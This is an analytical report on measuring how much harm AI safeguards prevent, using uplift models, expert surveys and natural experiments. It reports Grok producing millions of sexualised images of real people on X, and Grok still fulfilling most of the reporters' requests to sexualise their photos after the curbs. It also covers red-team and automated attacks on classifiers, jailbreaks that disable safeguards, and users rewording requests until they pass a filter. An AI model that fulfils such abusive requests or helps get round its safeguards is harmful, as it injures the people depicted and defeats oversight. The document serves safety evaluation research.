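Skilled testers are also expensive. In 2025, Anthropic offered up to $26,000 for a single method that worked across a range of dangerous questions. Automated testing may bring the cost down. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* compares an automated system with the people the company paid to find weaknesses in its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 cases and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the people had taken weeks to months. A developer can now test more often and against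 a stronger opponent. But attackers may eventually have similar systems, and a test that underestimated a safeguard when only people were looking for weaknesses could then overestimate it.

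## Turning test results into an estimate of harm averted

Suppose a test shows that getting past a filter takes 50 hours. How much harm the filter prevents depends on how many people would try, whether they would spend the 50 hours, and how much damage they would do if they succeeded. Clymer and colleagues combine these quantities in an "uplift model". They describe it as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but think it is generally more helpful than no model.

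### From hours to expected harm

The model covers novices, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The inputs are:

- a, the number of attempts per year
- D, the average damage per successful attempt
- f(t), the share of attempts in which the person invests time t
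- p(t), the chance of success for someone who invests time t

The chance of success depends on the available tools, so p(t) has three versions: pₙ with no AI model, pᵤ with an unprotected model, and pₛ with a safeguarded one. Specialists in the type of attack estimate a, D, f(t) and pₙ. They estimate pᵤ with the help of tests of what the AI model can do. The expected harm per year, R, is then:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

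The integral is the average chance of success, weighted by how many people spend each amount of time. If people fall into a few groups, the integral becomes a sum.

The results of the safeguard test come in when the developer works out pₛ. Let Q be the number of harmful requests that a novice makes per week with the unprotected model, and E(r) the extra time needed to get r requests past the safeguards. Then:

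pₛ(r/Q + E(r)) = pᵤ(r/Q)

In other words, a novice who has had r requests answered has the same chance of success with or without safeguards, but getting those answers takes longer with safeguards. As an invented example, suppose a novice makes ten requests a week, and getting 40 requests past the safeguards takes eight extra weeks. After 12 weeks with the safeguarded model, the novice has made only as much progress as they would have made in four weeks without safeguards.

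Clymer and colleagues use the model to calculate Rₛ − Rₙ, the risk that the safeguarded model adds compared with having no model. That is the right quantity for deciding whether to release the safeguarded model, but the harm that the safeguards avert is Rᵤ − Rₛ.

The paper's formula for Rₙ almost certainly contains a misprint. It uses pᵤ, the success curve for the unprotected model, although the paper defines pₙ for this purpose and describes the step correctly in words. Anyone who followed the printed formula would calculate Rₛ − Rᵤ, the negative of the harm averted. Any model whose safeguards had some effect would then seem to make the world safer than having no model.

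### A worked example

Suppose novices make 200 attempts a year to break into company networks, and each success causes $50 million of damage. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Time invested | Share of attempts | Success with no AI | Success with unprotected model | Success with safeguarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 60% | 0.3% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 12 weeks | 30% | 1.4% | 5% | 2% |
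| 26 weeks | 10% | 4% | 13% | 6% |
| Weighted average | | 1% | 4% | 1.5% |
| Successes per year | | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| Expected harm | | $100 million | $400 million | $150 million |

For the unprotected model, the average is 0.6 × 2% + 0.3 × 5% + 0.1 × 13%, or 4%. Multiplying by 200 attempts and $50 million gives $400 million.

The last column fits the formula for lost time. People who invest four weeks spend three of them getting past the safeguards. Those who invest 12 weeks lose eight, which leaves four weeks of useful work and a 2% chance of success. Those who invest 26 weeks lose about 12, which leaves about 14. Linear interpolation between a 5% chance at 12 useful weeks and a 13% chance at 26 gives them a chance of about 6%.

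The safeguards avert $250 million of harm a year, and the safeguarded model still adds $50 million compared with no AI. A developer could describe this as a 62.5% cut in total harm ($250 million out of $400 million) or as an 83% cut in the harm its model adds ($250 million out of $300 million). Both are correct, so the developer has to say which it means.

### Which inputs matter most

The number of attempts is usually the least certain input. The table shows how the estimate in the example changes with that number and with some other inputs.

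| Change to the example | Harm without safeguards | Harm with safeguards | Harm averted | Relative cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $400 million | $150 million | $250 million | 62.5% |
| 20 attempts a year | $40 million | $15 million | $25 million | 62.5% |
| 2,000 attempts a year | $4 billion | $1.5 billion | $2.5 billion | 62.5% |
| Everyone invests 4 weeks | $200 million | $50 million | $150 million | 75% |
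| Everyone invests 26 weeks | $1.3 billion | $600 million | $700 million | 54% |
| Success with safeguards is twice as likely | $400 million | $300 million | $100 million | 25% |

The harm averted varies by a factor of 100 between 20 and 2,000 attempts, while the relative cut stays the same. Attempts and damage per success appear in both Rᵤ and Rₛ, so they cancel when one is divided by the other:

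relative cut = 1 − (average success with safeguards ÷ average success without)

The time people invest doesn't cancel out of the estimate, but its effect is limited. The safeguards cut success by 75% for people who invest four weeks, 60% for those who invest 12, and 54% for those who invest 26, so the overall cut must lie between 54% and 75% for any mix of these groups.

A relative reduction is therefore usually better supported than a total, because it depends mainly on success rates, which developers can at least partly test, rather than on the number of attackers, which they mostly have to guess. Errors in those tests still affect the estimate, however. If novices with the safeguarded model are twice as likely to succeed as they were in the test, the reduction is 25% instead of 62.5%.

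A percentage is also not enough to determine whether a safeguard is worth its cost. If these safeguards cost $30 million a year, they are worth it with 200 attempts but not with 20. A developer that knows little about the number of attempts can still report the 62.5% and show how much harm would be averted at several possible numbers of attempts.

### Testing the assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions and admit that some are false. They argue that developers can make all of them conservative. Conservative assumptions, like pessimistic tests, are better suited to a release decision than to an estimate of harm averted.

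The estimate assumes that an AI model affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. But AI might also help attackers find richer victims. If each successful attempt with the unprotected model caused $60 million of damage instead of $50 million, harm without safeguards would be $480 million, and the safeguards would avert $330 million. Safeguards might also end an attempt altogether instead of delaying it, for example if a developer reports a banned user to the police.

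Another assumption is that safeguards don't change the number of attempts. But Righetti (2025) argues in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* that someone who expects a year of work and a 1% chance of success is less likely to start than someone who expects three months and a 20% chance. Righetti models individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic. In one scenario, AI enables an extra 10% of people with a science degree to make a virus such as influenza, and also helps plan attacks. Righetti assumes that this would make these graduates twice as likely to try. The estimated annual chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

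This model multiplies ability by willingness. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the graduates' success rate in the laboratory rises, to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their willingness rises, to one in a million per year. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000. A safeguard that lowers both could therefore avert much more harm than a model that assumes a fixed number of attempts would show.

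How much more harm deterrence averts depends on who gives up. Suppose the safeguards in the intrusion example also deter 50 of the 200 attempts. If the 50 are a typical mix, harm with safeguards falls from $150 million to $112.5 million. If all 50 would have invested only four weeks, it falls only to $137.5 million, because those people rarely succeed.

The two-week minimum is reasonable for a complicated attack but not for a scam that needs one convincing email. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is hard to justify when a few requests can cause significant harm. In those cases, an analyst would have to include short attempts and count a single leaked answer as a serious failure.

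They also assume that novices make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, and at a fixed daily rate. But someone who finds a way past a filter might ask everything in one afternoon, before the developer fixes it, and someone who fails might stop using the model. The formula for pₛ leaves out both possibilities, and it can give a chance of success below pₙ if safeguards take up nearly all of a person's time. Since that person could give up on the model and use other tools, an analyst should normally treat pₙ as the minimum for pₛ.

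Finally, the model treats attempts as independent. If each person's chance of success is correct, correlation between attempts doesn't change the expected harm, although it makes bad years worse. But those chances change when one person publishes a jailbreak that everyone can use. If a jailbreak disabled the safeguards in the intrusion example for three months of the year, and success rates immediately rose to their level without safeguards, expected harm would be $212.5 million (three-quarters of $150 million plus a quarter of $400 million). The safeguards would avert $187.5 million instead of $250 million.

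Success rates would probably rise more slowly than that, because attackers need time to use the model's help. Clymer and colleagues simulate a jailbreak that suddenly defeats all the safeguards. With their example inputs, the risk takes three months to pass the developer's limit, so a developer that responds within one month acts in time. They again hold the number of attempts constant, although news of a working jailbreak could attract people who would not otherwise have tried.

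### Asking experts for the numbers

Tests can't supply every input, so modellers ask experts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per successful attack. The researchers first estimated these factors for attackers without AI, then asked how each would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve security problems of a given difficulty.

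Murray's team put these questions to human experts for ransomware attacks on small companies. They used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and see each other's answers in between. Such methods are standard in high-stakes fields like nuclear safety, according to *Scalable Delphi* (2026). Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached took part. For each question, they gave a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay within the range. They then discussed their reasoning in an online workshop and answered again individually.

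To combine the answers, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times to produce a distribution of the total. Each draw uses only one expert's ranges because someone who expects many attackers may also expect them to do more damage. Averaging the experts' answers to each question first would hide how far apart their totals are.

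The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This is another reason to trust relative reductions more than totals, though Murray and colleagues point out that probabilities may vary less because they can't exceed 100%. Some answers were also odd. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was only a third of the figure without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the figure without AI.

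Because human experts take weeks or months to answer so many questions, the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different experts for all nine scenarios. In the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but some of its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Its estimate of the overall increase in risk could differ from theirs by more than a factor of ten.

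The width of the ranges can matter as much as the best guesses. For quantities, Murray and colleagues use a distribution with this average:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

If one person estimates that there will most likely be ten attackers, with a range from two to 100, the average is about 24. If someone else also says ten but gives a range from five to 15, the average is ten. In two of the nine scenarios, the results implied that the AI of late 2025 made attacks less harmful. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the language model, which often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the estimates without AI had. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

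These models can't yet show how much harm safeguards avert, because they assume that attackers have full use of the AI model's abilities. They estimate Rₙ and Rᵤ but not Rₛ. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts that comes closer to covering all three. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% for 2028. The estimate rose to 1.25% when experts were asked to assume that AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and fell back to 0.4% with safeguards.

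That is a cut of 68%, but the experts were considering AI developers' safeguards together with a legal duty for companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The survey result doesn't separate the effects of the two.

Experts can also be badly wrong. Before the results of Active Site's laboratory trial came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks, but only about 5% did. Virologists predicted 40%, while superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, predicted 16%. In the survey about epidemics, most participants instead underestimated AI. They thought it would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Analysts should therefore ask good forecasters as well as specialists,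 though one trial is not enough to show which group is generally better.

Estimates also become more uncertain with each step from people's abilities to the resulting harm. When Righetti asked six specialists and five superforecasters to review the epidemic model, their typical range for the number of people able to make a virus spanned a factor of about 10. The range spanned a factor of about 100 for the chance of an epidemic and about 1,000 for expected deaths.

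### How far apart good models can be

Estimates of the deaths averted by COVID-19 vaccines rely on modelled counterfactuals, and they differ considerably even though the data are far better than any available on AI misuse. Researchers had large vaccine trials, records of how many people were vaccinated, and death registers in many countries.

Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in one year based on officially reported COVID-19 deaths, or 19.8 million based on excess deaths (deaths above the normal number). HealthDay (2025) reported that Ioannidis and colleagues estimated about 2.5 million for a period almost four times as long. Another study estimated 2.4 million for the first eight months of 2021, according to CIDRAP's *Global COVID vaccination saved 2.4 million lives in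 first 8 months*.

| Estimate | Period | Area | Deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watson and colleagues, reported deaths | December 2020 to December 2021 | 185 countries and territories, without China | 14.4 million (13.7 to 15.9) |
| Watson and colleagues, excess deaths | Same | Same | 19.8 million (19.1 to 20.4) |
| Study described by CIDRAP | January to August 2021 | 141 countries | 2.4 million |
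| Ioannidis and colleagues | Start of vaccination to October 2024 | World | 2.5 million (1.4 to 4.0) |

The gap looks smaller than it is because the two estimates cover different periods. Ioannidis and colleagues attribute more than half of their 2.5 million to the period after November 2021, when the Omicron variant spread. That leaves about 1.1 million for roughly the year that Watson and colleagues studied, which is less than a tenth of even the lower Watson estimate.

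The methods differ too. Watson and colleagues simulated how the virus spread in each country, adjusted the simulation until it matched the recorded deaths, and then ran it again without vaccines. Ioannidis and colleagues used a simpler method, multiplying four numbers for each age group: the number of people vaccinated, the share who would otherwise have caught the virus, the share of those who would have died, and the vaccine's effectiveness. They left out indirect protection, which people get when vaccinated neighbours don't infect them. But direct protection accounts for 79% of Watson's higher estimate, so this omission explains only a small part of the gap.

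The vaccines' effectiveness can't explain the disagreement either. Ioannidis and colleagues assumed that vaccines prevented 75% of deaths before Omicron, and assuming 100% would have raised their estimate for that period by only a third. Most of the disagreement must therefore be about how many people would have caught the virus and died without vaccines. The relative effect of a vaccine on an exposed person was much better established than the total number of deaths prevented.

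Each published range covers uncertainty about some inputs but not about the choice of data or model. Watson's two ranges come from the same model and differ only in the data on deaths, yet they don't overlap. For low-income countries, the estimate based on excess deaths is about nine times the other. Someone estimating the harm that AI safeguards avert should therefore try more than one model, and not rely on the range from a single model.

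The assumption about how people would behave without protection matters especially for AI safeguards. Watson and colleagues assumed that without vaccines, people and governments would have taken the same precautions as they actually did, because they saw no reliable way to predict a different response. But more deaths would probably have led to more precautions. Companies might likewise improve their defences if AI models had no safeguards. If that reduced the eight intrusions in the earlier example to six, the safeguards would avert $150 million of damage from intrusions instead of $250 million. An estimate should also include the cost of the extra defences that the safeguards save companies from buying.

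## Comparing places and periods with and without the safeguard

Any model of harm averted has to assume what people would do without the safeguard. Sometimes an analyst can observe this instead, because the safeguard covers only some users, or starts or fails on a particular date. A fair comparison needs similar people with and without the safeguard, and the same measure of harm for both. The change must also have happened for reasons unrelated to the harm, in which case researchers call it a natural experiment. A filter that a company adds during a scandal usually fails this last condition, because misuse that peaks during a scandal would probably fall afterwards anyway.

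A comparison group can show how much would have changed anyway. In an invented example, a developer adds a filter in one country first because the version in that country's language happened to be ready. Scams using the developer's model fall there from 400 a month to 240. In a similar country without the filter, they fall from 500 to 400, a 20% drop. The same percentage drop in the first country would have left 320 scams a month, so the filter prevented about 80 of them, and the other 80 of the 160-scam drop would have happened without it.

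This method, known as difference-in-differences, assumes that the two countries would have followed the same trend without the filter. The same trend can mean the same percentage change or the same change in the number of scams, and the estimate depends on which is used. If the first country would have had 100 fewer scams instead of 20% fewer, the filter prevented only 60. The analyst should choose between the two before seeing the results.

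### The restrictions on Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, an AI chatbot with a public account there, to undress people in photos, and Grok posted the results publicly. On 31 December Elon Musk, whose company xAI owns X and makes Grok, shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted the images using data from a company that collects posts on X. Grok posted 311,762 in the nine days before Musk's post and over 4.4 million in the next nine.

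X then limited image generation by Grok's account to paying subscribers around 9 January. On 14 or 15 January, depending on the time zone, it announced that the account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing.

Several groups measured how many of the images were sexual. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 images, one to find women and the other to detect sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classified 12,995 of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Applying that proportion to about 4.6 million images over 11 days gives an estimate of three million sexualised images. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) used an AI model to look for people in "minimal attire", such as underwear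 or bikinis, in 20,000 images that 8,500 users had requested, and checked 100 by hand. Bouchaud's organisation, AI Forensics, repeated the measurement after the first restriction and published the result in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026).

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) covers a later period. The researchers collected about two million public conversations with Grok and looked for cases where it complied with a user's explicit request to sexualise a real person. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of them.

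| Source | Period | What counted | Share of images or image conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| AI Forensics | 13–14 January | People in minimal attire | Below 10% |
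| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February–27 March | Explicit requests to sexualise a real person that Grok fulfilled | About 3% |

The 65% and 3% figures measure different things, so they don't show how much the problem shrank. The Center for Countering Digital Hate counted images of anyone in swimwear, which could include an invented person or a user's own holiday photo, while Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests about real people. Estimates for early January alone range from 41% to the 85% that TechSpot attributes to the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh. With 20,000 images, the sampling error on the 65% is less than one percentage point, so nearly all of this variation comes from differences in definitions, classifiers and dates.

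The fall from 53% to below 10% is the best comparison because the same organisation looked for the same kind of clothing both times. However, AI Forensics gives no sample size for the second figure, and the first period covers the six days before Musk's post and the two days after it.

### What else changed in January

A share also doesn't measure the number of images. Grok posted an average of about 35,000 images a day before Musk's post and 490,000 a day after it. If half the images in both periods showed people in minimal attire, Grok posted about 17,000 of those a day before and 245,000 after. Cutting the share to 10% at the higher volume would leave 49,000 a day, a fall of 80%. But if the craze had died out and the volume had returned to its old level, the number would have fallen by 93% without any safeguard.

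Nobody seems to have published a total for the weeks after the restrictions, but Conger and colleagues write that the paywall significantly reduced the number of images. Two other studies also suggest a fall. Bouchaud found that at least a quarter of the posts mentioning Grok around the new year were requests for images. In February and March, Grok produced an image in 51,477 (2.5%) of the 2,039,067 conversations that Fontana and colleagues collected. Bouchaud counted requests, while Fontana and colleagues counted conversations in which Grok produced an image, so the difference doesn't show a tenfold fall in demand. But it is so large that Grok was probably making far fewer images on X.

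The cause of the decline is harder to establish. Musk's post had started the surge, and interest would have faded eventually. Public outrage may have discouraged some users and made others curious. Governments also opened investigations. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January, so some users lost access regardless of any filter.

The paywall also changed who was requesting images. According to AI Forensics, verified users made 22% of the images before it and virtually all of them afterwards. If only 10% of verified users' images had shown people in minimal attire all along (an invented figure), the share among other users must have been about 65% before the paywall to produce the overall 53%. Excluding those other users would then explain the whole fall without any filter. Verified users probably weren't so different from the rest, but the published figures don't rule out such a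 difference. The second measurement was also taken before X announced its filter, or at about the same time.

Conger and colleagues provide more direct evidence that a filter had an effect. After the announcement, Grok's account largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis, which it had been fulfilling in huge numbers, but it still put them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

The restrictions on X did not cover Grok's own app and website. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the app still let people make images without a subscription, and AI Forensics found that users could get far more explicit images there than on X. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how nine reporters uploaded photos of themselves to the chatbot and asked for sexualised versions, often adding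 that the person pictured had not consented. Grok fulfilled 45 of the first 55 requests, according to dev.ua. The test shows that the chatbot was still unsafe, but not whether it had become safer, because the reporters had not run the same test in December.

So the restrictions very probably reduced the number of sexualised images that Grok posted on X, but nobody can say by how much, or how many of those images people made in private instead. An image on X could humiliate someone in front of a large audience, so the harm may fall if people make the images in a private app instead, even if they make just as many. The restrictions also did little to remove older images. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

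Fontana and colleagues point out that all their data come from after the restrictions, so they can't tell whether abuse rose or fell. They had asked X for access to data in late 2025, and X refused. Their 3% also leaves out 1,436 conversations whose images were no longer available, perhaps because X had removed them. If all of those were abusive, the share would be nearly 6%. Nine users accounted for 20% of the confirmed cases, so the figure could change noticeably from month to month if a few people left or were banned.

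Comparing Grok with its rivals is no easier. The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), which investigates online abuse, collected over 1,600 requests made to Grok in one hour on 7 January. CIR's *Grok’d* notes that people had abused ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana "far less visibly", and suggests that even the basic safeguards on those tools can be effective. That is plausible, since CIR found that more than half of the requests to Grok used similar or repeated wording that a filter could easily catch. But Grok published its images, while the other two normally show theirs only to the person who asked, so abuse of those tools would be less visible even if it were just as common.

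X could have produced much better evidence with little effort. It could have sent the same few hundred test requests to the account, the app and the website every day from December, and had reviewers apply one definition to a random sample of each day's images. If it had also published the daily totals, outsiders could have separated the effect of the filter from the fall in demand.

### Building a comparison from other forums

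Unlike the Grok figures, a study of another attempt to suppress sexual deepfakes had a comparison group. On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a bill that made it a crime to publish such images without consent. Within a week, MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known websites for them, shut down after a service provider dropped it. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro examined what happened on three other forums over 48 weeks in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026).

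Each forum had sections for deepfakes and sections for other kinds of pornography. The researchers combined the other sections into a "synthetic control", a weighted mixture whose activity had closely followed that of the deepfake sections before the bill passed. They then used the mixture's later activity to estimate what would have happened in the deepfake sections without the two events.

Suppose a deepfake section of a forum and its synthetic control both had 100 posts a week before the bill, and afterwards the deepfake section had 150 and the control had 120. A simple before-and-after comparison would show an increase of 50 posts a week, but 20 of those reflect a general rise in activity on the forum, so the estimated effect of the bill is 30.

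On all three forums, deepfake activity stayed level with the synthetic control or rose above it. This is good evidence that the two events did not scare people away from these forums. It is weaker evidence about total deepfake activity, because the study did not subtract the posts that would have appeared on MrDeepfakes. The two events were too close together for the study to separate their effects. Image generators were improving throughout the period, which would increase the number of deepfakes but not of other pornography, and the synthetic control can't correct for that. On one forum, activity rose before the bill passed, which suggests another cause, unless users were anticipating the law.

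### An accidental gap in Anthropic's filters

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's contractor chats ran without the company's biological weapons classifiers. This gap has two features of a good natural experiment. It was accidental, so nobody timed it to coincide with a change in misuse, and it was large. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's summary of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged conversations.

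Anthropic later had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the contractors and its own staff had typed on these systems.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| Exercises in which people test the model by seeking harmful answers | 378 |
| Everyone else | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 |

Staff read all 62 transcripts from everyone else and 30 random ones from the test exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk.

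That conclusion may well be right, but the gap is weak evidence of how much harm the classifiers prevent among the public. The contractors were doing paid work under their own names, and few people would use an employer's system to plan an attack. They presumably didn't know the filters were off, so someone who wanted to make a weapon had no particular reason to seek a job there. Anthropic concedes that such a person could probably have got one, since many vendors screened their workers poorly.

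The group was also too small. Even if contractors were just like everyone else, a group of 50,000 could easily contain nobody dangerous, so finding no misuse puts only a loose upper limit on how common misuse is. The result also depends on how many harmful conversations Claude Sonnet 5 missed. Anthropic could estimate that number from the test exercises, where it knows people were trying to get harmful answers.

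A real comparison would also need a second group. Anthropic could run the same search on contractors' chats from after April 2026, when the classifiers were on, to see whether the classifiers changed what people asked. Searching ordinary customers' chats would show how much contractors differ from them.

The gap is more informative about the safeguard's coverage. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had not considered these systems, and the company has since raised its rating of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". It also thinks other, similar gaps are now more likely. thezvi agrees that this is the right thing to worry about, and comments that someone who claimed to have beaten the classifiers might well have bypassed them instead of defeating them. An estimate of harm averted that assumes a filter is always on should therefore allow for undiscovered gaps.

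### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

Another interruption began on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). In principle, researchers could compare misuse before, during and after those 19 days.

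Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, a period that includes the withdrawal. But it presents selected cases, and almost all of them involved less advanced models that stayed available. Anthropic's count of 11.4 million banned accounts covers six months, so it would not show a change over less than three weeks.

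Better data would still not measure the effect of the safeguards, because the withdrawal removed the models along with them. The baseline would be the best alternative tools, not the same models without safeguards. Nineteen days is also a short time for a serious attack, and an attacker might have waited.

### Field tests of rules against money laundering

Researchers on money laundering have created their own comparisons by posing as customers. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 firms in over 180 countries. The firms set up companies for clients, and the emails came from invented consultants who wanted a company without revealing its owner. International standards call for such firms to establish who their customers are, because criminals can use anonymous companies to hide money.

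In 48% of their replies, the firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they did not ask for any identity documents. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries such as the United States.

The researchers also varied the emails at random. Some mentioned the international rules, some offered extra money for secrecy, and some came from customers whose background suggested corruption or terrorism. Because this was random, any large difference in the replies must come from the wording. Reminding firms of the rules did not make them more likely to comply, and offering extra money made them less likely to ask for certified documents.

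This is strong evidence about whether firms apply a safeguard, and much better than asking them or counting their reports. It doesn't show how much laundering the rules prevent. Some firms that never replied may have been turning away a suspicious customer, while others may have ignored an unsolicited email. And a criminal who gets an anonymous company still has to open a bank account for it.

Other researchers have used a US property rule to try to measure the effect on criminals' behaviour. In 2016, the Treasury began ordering title insurers, which protect property buyers against rival claims to ownership, to identify the people behind companies that bought expensive homes without a mortgage. The first orders covered homes above $3 million in Manhattan and above $1 million in Miami-Dade County. Later orders added more places and lowered the thresholds.

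Hundtofte and Rantala's *Anonymous Capital Flows and U.S. Housing Markets* (2018) found that companies' all-cash purchases fell by about 70% after anonymity ended. But Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi's *The impact of beneficial ownership transparency on illicit purchases of U.S. property* (2022) found no effect.

Since both studies examined the same policy, the difference must come mainly from the data, the period or the comparison areas. Neither team could tell whether a buyer wanted to hide, so both used purchases by a company with no recorded mortgage as a proxy. Most such purchases may be innocent. A change in how a county or a data supplier records mortgages or buyers' names would also look like a change in behaviour.

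The choice of period could also matter, because the first orders lasted only about six months before the Treasury renewed them, and some secretive buyers may have waited for them to expire. A study of the first months would then show a large fall in these buyers' purchases that disappears over a longer period. Good comparison areas are also hard to find, because few places have a property market like Manhattan's or Miami's. If foreign demand for luxury flats fell in 2016 for other reasons, ordinary counties would not show what would have happened without the orders.

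A fall of 70% would also be surprisingly large, because it would mean that most of these buyers cared enough about secrecy to change their plans. The later study covered more orders and more years, so its result probably deserves more weight. But even if the true effect was zero, that would not prove that disclosure can't work. Buyers may have ignored the rule because the information went to the Treasury and not to the public, or because they expected nobody to check it.

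### Introducing a safeguard in stages

A developer can create a comparison deliberately by introducing a safeguard to one group at a time, in random order. The groups still waiting show what would have happened without it. If managers choose the order instead, they will probably start where misuse is worst, and the groups will not be comparable.

The main danger is that a safeguard in one group changes the amount of harm in the other. Suppose a developer sells its model through 40 companies and gives a new filter to a random 20 of them in January and the rest in April (all numbers are invented). Without the filter, each group would have had 130 cases of fraud from January to March. The filter removes 40 cases from the first group, but 20 of them occur in the second group instead because the offenders switch companies. The developer compares 90 cases in the first group with 150 in the second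 and concludes that the filter prevented 60. It actually prevented 20, because the total across both groups fell from 260 to 240.

Assigning whole countries or industries instead of individual companies reduces this problem, because people move between them less easily. But it also leaves fewer groups to compare, so chance has a larger effect on the result. To detect movement, the developer can check whether fraud rises in the second half when the first half gets the filter.

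### Comparing cases just above and below a threshold

Many safeguards give each request or comment a score and block it if the score passes a threshold. If the threshold is 80, the system removes a comment that scores 81 but leaves up one that scores 79, even though the two are hardly different. Researchers can therefore compare what happens after comments just above and just below the threshold. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, requires no change to the safeguard.

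Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2023) used it on 412 million Facebook comments in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*. When Facebook's system deleted a comment, the commenter broke the rules less often afterwards, and so did other participants in threads of up to 20 comments. The effect on rule-breaking lasted longer than the effect on how much people commented, which suggests that deletion discouraged bad behaviour more than participation. Hiding comments instead of deleting them had small effects that could be due to chance.

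Systems often don't act on every case above the threshold, and human moderators remove some below it, so the calculation needs a correction. In an invented example, crossing the threshold raises the chance of deletion from 20% to 70% and lowers the share of authors who break the rules again from 12% to 9%. The threshold changes whether deletion happens for only half of authors, so deletion reduces repeat offending among them by about six percentage points (3 ÷ 0.5).

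An AI developer could do the same with refusals or account bans, for example by comparing how often users on either side of the threshold make another harmful request within a month. The result would apply only to borderline cases. Someone who scores 99 may be far more determined than someone who scores 81, so a safeguard might deter the second but not the first. Comparing later requests also wouldn't show what users did with another company's model.

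The method fails if people can control their scores. A user who keeps rewording a request until it gets through will end up just below the threshold, so persistent users will be more common just below it than just above. Using only each person's first request about a subject avoids much of this problem. An unusually large number of requests just below the threshold is a warning sign that people are controlling their scores.

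### Letting a random share through

Once a filter blocks something, it is hard to check whether the filter was right. When a payment company blocks a purchase as fraudulent, there is no charge for a customer to dispute, so the company can't tell whether it stopped a thief or turned away an honest buyer. Engineers at the payment company Stripe have described solving this by letting through a small random share of the payments that the filter would block and seeing which turn out to be fraudulent.

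The share let through can vary with the risk, as long as the analyst corrects for it. Suppose a filter would block 10,000 borderline payments and 1,000 very suspicious ones, each worth $100 (these numbers are also invented). The company lets through 5% of the borderline payments and 1% of the very suspicious ones.

| | Borderline | Very suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Payments the filter would block | 10,000 | 1,000 |
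| Let through at random | 500 | 10 |
| Fraudulent among those | 100 | 8 |
| Each one represents | 20 payments | 100 payments |
| Estimated fraud in the whole group | 2,000 | 800 |

The filter would stop about 2,800 fraudulent payments, worth $280,000, and turn away about 8,200 honest customers. Learning both numbers costs $10,800, from 108 frauds. The figure for very suspicious payments is less certain because it is based on only ten cases.

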